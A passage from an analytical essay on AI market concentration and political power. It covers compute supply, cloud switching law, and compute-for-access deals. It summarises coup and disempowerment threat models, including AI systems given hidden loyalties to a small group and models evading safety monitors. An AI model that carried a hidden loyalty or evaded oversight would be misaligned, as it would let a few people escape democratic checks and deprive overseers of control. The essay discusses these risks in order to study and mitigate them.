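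This method helps people whom the market would ignore, such as a linguist who works on a language with few speakers. But it is slow and limited, and a committee can have favourites, as a company can. The pilot also relied on gifts from companies that control the choke points. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and services, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. A donor can lose interest, and a researcher who has learned to work in Microsoft's cloud may later become its customer. In 2025 the foundation invited organisations to bid to run a permanent version.

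### Power and land in exchange for access

A country that can't afford its own frontier model might trade for access to one. Leicht's *Cut Off* proposes that American allies offer cheap electricity and good sites for data centres, and that developers or hyperscalers promise in return always to provide frontier models there. This is usually called compute-for-access. In practice, a developer would promise to also sell in the host country any model it sells to the public in the US.

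Developers are short of capacity, so they have a reason to listen. Leicht thinks a country could get such a promise if it delivered a gigawatt within one to two years. Amazon's contract with Anthropic covers up to five gigawatts, so one more would be useful. If the developer broke its promise, the host could cut off the power and leave the investors with an expensive building full of idle chips. Leicht also expects the companies to protect their investment by lobbying against any US government effort to restrict access abroad.

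No deal had such a guarantee when Leicht spoke to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. The United Arab Emirates had struggled just to get permission to import the chips and was in no position to ask for more. A project in Norway might have included some form of guarantee, but the parties negotiated it before access to frontier models became an urgent concern, and OpenAI later partly withdrew. Britain's technology agreement with the US ran into trouble when American negotiators raised food safety standards. OpenAI then pulled back from its British data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

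A signed guarantee could fail in several ways, most obviously if the US government forbids the supplier to deliver. A contract can't make an American company break American law, and suppliers usually insist on a clause that excuses them in such cases. Leicht relies on lobbying to prevent these orders, but its record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic could not stop the White House from blocking its wider release of Mythos, or the Commerce Department from restricting Fable 5, although the department withdrew that order within three weeks.

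The guarantee might also hold and still be of no use. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone, British and American customers alike lost access, which would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. Leicht accepts this. He sees the deals as insurance against the United States keeping commercially valuable models for itself, and thinks that a country that wants restricted models such as Mythos would also have to meet American security standards. Permission to buy a model also doesn't make it affordable. In a shortage, a developer could release its newest model in Oslo on the same day as in New York and sell very little of it there, unless the contract also reserved capacity.

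Cutting off the power is also a clumsy threat, because the host would lose tax revenue, frighten other investors and perhaps shut down hospital software running in the same building. The threat could work against a developer that breaks its word for commercial reasons, because that developer has a choice, but it would do little against one that is obeying an order.

Leicht's more ambitious alternative is for a group of allied democracies to build a frontier model. He estimates that this would take $500 billion over four years and about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, more than four times as many as in all seven gigafactories combined. He doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share, and the project would still need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. But he regards it as the only complete protection for a country that believes it must have the best models.

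### The right to leave a cloud supplier

Cheaper switching would help customers who already have an alternative. The EU's Data Act, most of which took effect on 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave a supplier with at most two months' notice. The supplier must help the customer export its data and normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unworkable. Until 12 January 2027 it can charge only what the switch costs it. From that date it cannot charge for the switch, including for transferring data out of its cloud.

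Transfer fees matter much more to some customers than to others. Willison noted that the full-precision weights of GLM-5.2 are a 1.51-terabyte download. If a cloud company charges 8 cents per gigabyte for outgoing data, moving the model costs about $120. Moving a video company's 10-petabyte archive costs $800,000, which might well deter the company from doing it.

The Data Act leaves the larger obstacles to switching providers in place. A customer that has promised to spend $10 million over three years may still owe a penalty if it leaves after one. A team that has tuned its software for Amazon's Trainium chips would also still have to adapt it to run on other chips.

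The Commission has also looked at the cloud companies under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. On 18 November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers for cloud computing, even though neither met the law's numerical thresholds. It aimed to finish both within about 12 months. In a third investigation, the Commission is assessing whether the law's duties suit cloud services, since many of those duties were written with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind.

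Gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act would require Amazon and Microsoft to make it easy for customers to take their data elsewhere, and would bar them from imposing disproportionate conditions on those who cancel. The European Commission could fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they disobeyed. But the act's duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not cloud services, so it would not force Amazon to rent chips to a European start-up ahead of Anthropic.

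## Whether market control could become lasting political power

Competition law protects customers from companies that overcharge them or shut them out. Some researchers worry that the people who control advanced AI could also gain lasting power over governments and voters, which they consider a larger danger.

1. Advanced AI becomes a necessary input, so companies, armies and public offices can't keep up without it. This is partly observed. A code editor such as Cursor could hardly sell without good models, but a furniture shop can still book its own lorries.

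2. Few people control it. This is observed for chips and frontier models. It is much less true of protocols, since anyone may use MCP for free.

3. Those in control favour themselves or selected customers. This is observed. Meta kept its own assistant on WhatsApp while it banned the others, and Anthropic picked about 50 organisations for Mythos Preview, though with a better reason.

4. The advantage compounds, because a leader can use its AI to build better AI and its profits to buy more chips. This is partly observed. AI does speed up AI research, but the leaders haven't clearly pulled away from everyone else.

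5. Governments come to depend on the companies. There are only early signs of this. The US National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview in the spring, but an agency can use a product without being unable to replace it.

6. Ordinary checks, such as courts, elections and competitors, weaken. This is a forecast. In 2026 the European Commission overruled Meta, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

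Doubt about each step in a chain like this lowers the chance of the whole. If someone accepts the first three steps and gives each of the other three a 50% chance, provided that the ones before it have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Most people would still consider that far too high a risk of losing democratic government. These figures are only illustrative, and some versions of the argument skip several steps.

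### Four versions of the argument

Leicht published *Cut Off* in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He expects access to frontier models to become scarce and selective for three reasons. He thinks developers will hold back models that criminals could misuse or competitors could distil, and that they will lack the chips to serve everyone. He also expects the US government to want a say in who gets access, at first for security and later to gain leverage in trade and diplomacy.

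He describes a queue in which American security agencies get a new model first, then trusted American companies, then firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else gets it months later, mostly inside chatbots and other finished products, and often with too few tokens to use it well. By the time access is open to all, the release of the next model has already begun.

Events since May support about half of this forecast. The US government did restrict a model, and the Mythos models are still available only to vetted users. But anyone can buy their public counterpart, Fable 5.2. Leicht also expected a successor to Mythos to be no cheaper than the original, yet Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did.

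Leicht is mainly concerned with countries. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he considers what might happen if one nation reliably had the best models 4 to 12 months before the rest. It could use each lead to get ahead in research, software and AI itself, until the others had permanently lost influence.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe training a frontier AI model as a large fixed cost. If it is $1 billion, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $10. They found fierce competition among the leading developers, but they worry that the market could tip towards one of them, and that companies active in several layers could favour their own products. Sharp and colleagues cite them on a related feedback loop, in which a dominant firm's data improves its agents, better agents attract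 more users, and the users supply more data. But they also think cheap agents could have the opposite effect by letting a start-up do work that used to require a large staff.

The most alarming scenario comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how one person or a small group could seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They identify three dangers:

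- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that far exceeds human experts at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

All three require much more capable AI than existed when they wrote, and they make no claim about how many people would attempt this.

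In this scenario, chips limit how many AI workers someone can run. Davidson and colleagues assume that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which could do roughly 10²³ useful operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion AI workers. The same calculation for Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives between 10,000 and 100 million. Each range spans a factor of 10,000, but at any given efficiency, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many workers.

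*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and citizens may lose influence even if nobody seizes power and no law changes. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few automated industries, for example, has less to fear from a general strike.

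These versions rely on market control to very different degrees.

| Version | Compute | Protocols | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Essential: developers can't serve everyone | No part | Important: only some customers can pay for enough tokens |
| Korinek and Vipra | Essential: the cost of compute keeps newcomers out | Minor: could help a company favour its own products | Important: the largest developer can charge less |
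| Davidson and colleagues | Important for exclusive access, less so for hidden or personal loyalty | No part | Minor: rising costs could leave only one leading developer |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not required | Not required | Cheap AI would speed up the process |

Breaking up every AI company would do little about gradual disempowerment, and might speed it up if AI became cheaper as a result. Protocols hardly feature in any of the four versions, and control over them seems more dangerous to hauliers and app makers than to democracy.

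Prices could also affect politics more directly. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could use many agents to overwhelm public consultations or run influence campaigns. At the earlier estimate of $2.18 per task, a hundred GPT-6.2 Astra agents could write a thousand detailed submissions a day for $2,180, and short letters would cost far less. Lobby groups could afford this, but so could many citizens' groups, which could use agents to draft their own policy proposals. Officials who receive thousands of such letters may stop reading them, which would hurt both kinds of group.

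### What the railways did with their power

American railways in the late nineteenth century show that control over a necessary service can become political power. In 1872, three railways secretly agreed to favour a group of oil refiners called the South Improvement Company. Ida Tarbell described the terms in *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904). Shipping a barrel of crude oil to Cleveland would cost 80 cents. Members would get 40 cents of that back, plus 40 cents for every barrel their competitors shipped, so competitors would have subsidised the companies trying to ruin them.

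The plan leaked, and public anger ended it within weeks, before it took effect. But in those weeks John D. Rockefeller, one of its members, bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland, according to Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998). The refiners who sold out did not get their businesses back when the plan collapsed. A favoured customer can therefore gain a lasting position from a brief or merely expected advantage.

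The Southern Pacific's influence in California lasted much longer. Many farmers there had no other practical way to get their crops to market. In 1879 voters approved a constitution that created an elected commission to control railway rates, but the commission did little for three decades, and many Californians blamed the railway's influence over its members. Historians still disagree about how complete that influence was. In 1910 Hiram Johnson won the governorship with a promise to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics, and the state gave the commission real powers the next year. Congress was almost as slow, banning secret rebates in 1887 but not clearly letting the federal commission set maximum rates until 1906.

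Voters did win in the end, but this is the weakest part of the comparison with AI. American railways employed about a million people by 1900, who could vote, strike and talk to journalists. A railway also couldn't do the work of a soldier or a tax inspector. If AI systems replaced most of a company's staff and much of a government's, these restraints would weaken, and a reformer like Johnson might have fewer allies.

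In other ways, AI companies are in a weaker position than the railways were. A railway line lasts for decades, and a second line through the same valley is seldom profitable. A frontier model can lose its lead in months, so its developer has to keep improving its models to stay ahead. But California could regulate the tracks within its borders, while most countries that use Claude or GPT have no similar power over the companies that make them.

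### Several strong companies compete

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competing for one another's customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their top prices in November 2026. This competition is a good reason to doubt that one of them will soon be able to dictate terms to the whole economy.

Competition among AI developers is a much weaker protection against a coup. Davidson and colleagues think the danger would be far higher with a single leading developer, but they still consider it serious with several. Seizing a state requires overcoming its defences, which doesn't require a monopoly on AI. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not or would not intervene. A general who controlled enough of an army's robots could attempt the same thing, even if many companies sold AI.

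Competition helps more if governments use it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A market with three good suppliers lets a defence ministry split its purchases, but the ministry may still buy everything from one because that is cheaper or simpler.

### Even the leaders carry heavy costs

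Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, and made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. It may therefore seem too fragile to dominate anyone. If customers left, it could go bankrupt long before it gained any political power.

But financial trouble doesn't necessarily break up control. After the financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of US track went into receivership, under managers appointed by courts. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of the bankrupt lines into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. If a big AI developer failed, its chips and models would probably go to a creditor or a competitor, perhaps one of the companies that already rent it chips. Heavy costs are a good reason to doubt that today's leaders will still lead in ten years, but because they also keep newcomers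 out, they give little reason to expect a larger number of leading companies.

### Better algorithms reduce the need for compute

If better methods can replace chips, owning the chips should matter less over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) provides the best evidence for this. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed higher.

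Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents, running at a fifth of their peak speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. A company with a twentieth as many chips could do it in seven weeks, if it knew Anthropic's methods.

Kaplan's comparison of older models suggests how much methods matter. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors as "loss". They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3) had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three, with a loss of 0.876, but its score of 137 was lower than those of o1 and o3. According to backslashN (2026),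 in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has clarified that the figure of 10²⁶ covers the compute used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

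speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company that doubles its research compute but keeps the same researchers speeds up its research by about 37%, and one with ten times the compute speeds it up 2.8-fold. The effect would be larger if AI systems did the research themselves, because chips would then supply the labour as well as the experiments. The formula's exponents for labour and compute add up to one, so ten times the chips would make research ten times as fast. By this formula, chips matter more as AI takes over research, even if each model needs fewer of them. The exponents are only estimates, and the formula assumes that good ideas don't get harder to find.

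AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50%, because more productive researchers would also have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more research compute.

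Faster progress does not necessarily widen a developer's lead. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times as fast in 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, although its models have not become more capable at anything like that rate. If all the leading developers speed up together, none gets further ahead of the others. They could still leave everyone else behind, but the best open-weight models were only months behind in December 2026.

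As algorithms improve, developers with fewer chips will probably be able to build capable models eventually. The largest owners of chips could still stay ahead, because they can run the most experiments and keep the results secret. If someone publishes or steals those results, smaller developers can catch up quickly.

### Governments can overrule companies

The US government took Anthropic's newest models off the market with a single letter, and no AI company has shown comparable power over a government.

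But when a government overrules a company, the power to exclude people passes to officials. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI companies, among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Leicht gives the less dramatic example of an intelligence agency that secretly exploits flaws in other countries' software. The agency would want to know which of these flaws a new model can find, and might want to delay the model's release so it could use them before anyone repairs them. The public would hear only that the model was dangerous, which might also be true.

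Most governments can't overrule an American company's decision about its best model, but a few have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Japan, South Korea and several European countries are good at occupying bottlenecks in the supply chain. He thinks such positions create at least some mutual dependence, but Kenya has no comparable position.

Even the US government could lose some of its freedom to act. It was able to switch off Fable 5 easily because hardly anyone depended on the model yet. If tax offices and hospitals had relied on it for three years, a sudden ban would have hurt the government as much as Anthropic. This is a good reason for public bodies to be able to change suppliers from the start, even if it costs them more.

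### The safety case for having few suppliers

A few developers are easier to inspect than many. METR could interview about 15 Anthropic employees and study internal data on unreleased models because it was looking at one company. It could probably do the same at four or five companies, but not at five hundred.

A few companies can also agree more easily to slow down. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants developers to share measurements of how capable their models are, whether the models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would check the results from inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because it was worried about self-improving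 AI. One careless developer could make such restraint pointless, and having more developers makes it more likely that one is careless.

Wide access also spreads dangerous abilities. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open-weight developer who stayed four months behind the frontier would put American defenders "on a clock", because terrorists and hostile states would get every new ability four months later. He also wants to avoid scarce access, so in *Cut Off* he suggests reducing the need to restrict models by making the world harder to attack, for instance by screening the manufacture of dangerous biological material. Even Davidson and colleagues, who consider concentrated control of AI a grave danger, would accept a centralised project if it were necessary to reduce other risks.

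The same controls serve whoever holds them. A company that can refuse to serve criminals can also refuse competitors, and a licensing office keeps all its powers when a new administration takes over. Inspectors may depend on the company they inspect. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable aim for both safety and profit. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

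Inspection is also becoming harder because dangerous models may need less training compute than inspectors look for. Some rules and proposals identify such models by the compute used to train them. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations and thinks a threshold at that level could miss capable models. It also reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. On LessWrong, backslashN worries that international agreements to monitor large data centres may already come too late, because smaller, unmonitored ones could train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable may well have needed more. If backslashN is right, having only a few large chip owners offers less safety than it seems to, because inspectors watching their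 data centres could miss dangerous models trained elsewhere.

Davidson and colleagues propose a compromise between general release and exclusive control. Developers would share their most powerful systems with several independent parties, which could then check on one another. A legislature's investigators, for example, could use the same model as the ministry under investigation. Developers would also need security measures that bind their own senior executives, so that nobody could secretly remove a model's safeguards or give it a hidden loyalty.

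Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful enough leader might abolish these protections, but argue that one person cannot remove some of them, such as oversight by another branch of government, and that a leader who never sees an opportunity to seize power may never try. This depends on setting up the protections early. California created its railway commission when the Southern Pacific was already strong enough to influence it, and then took about thirty years to make it work.
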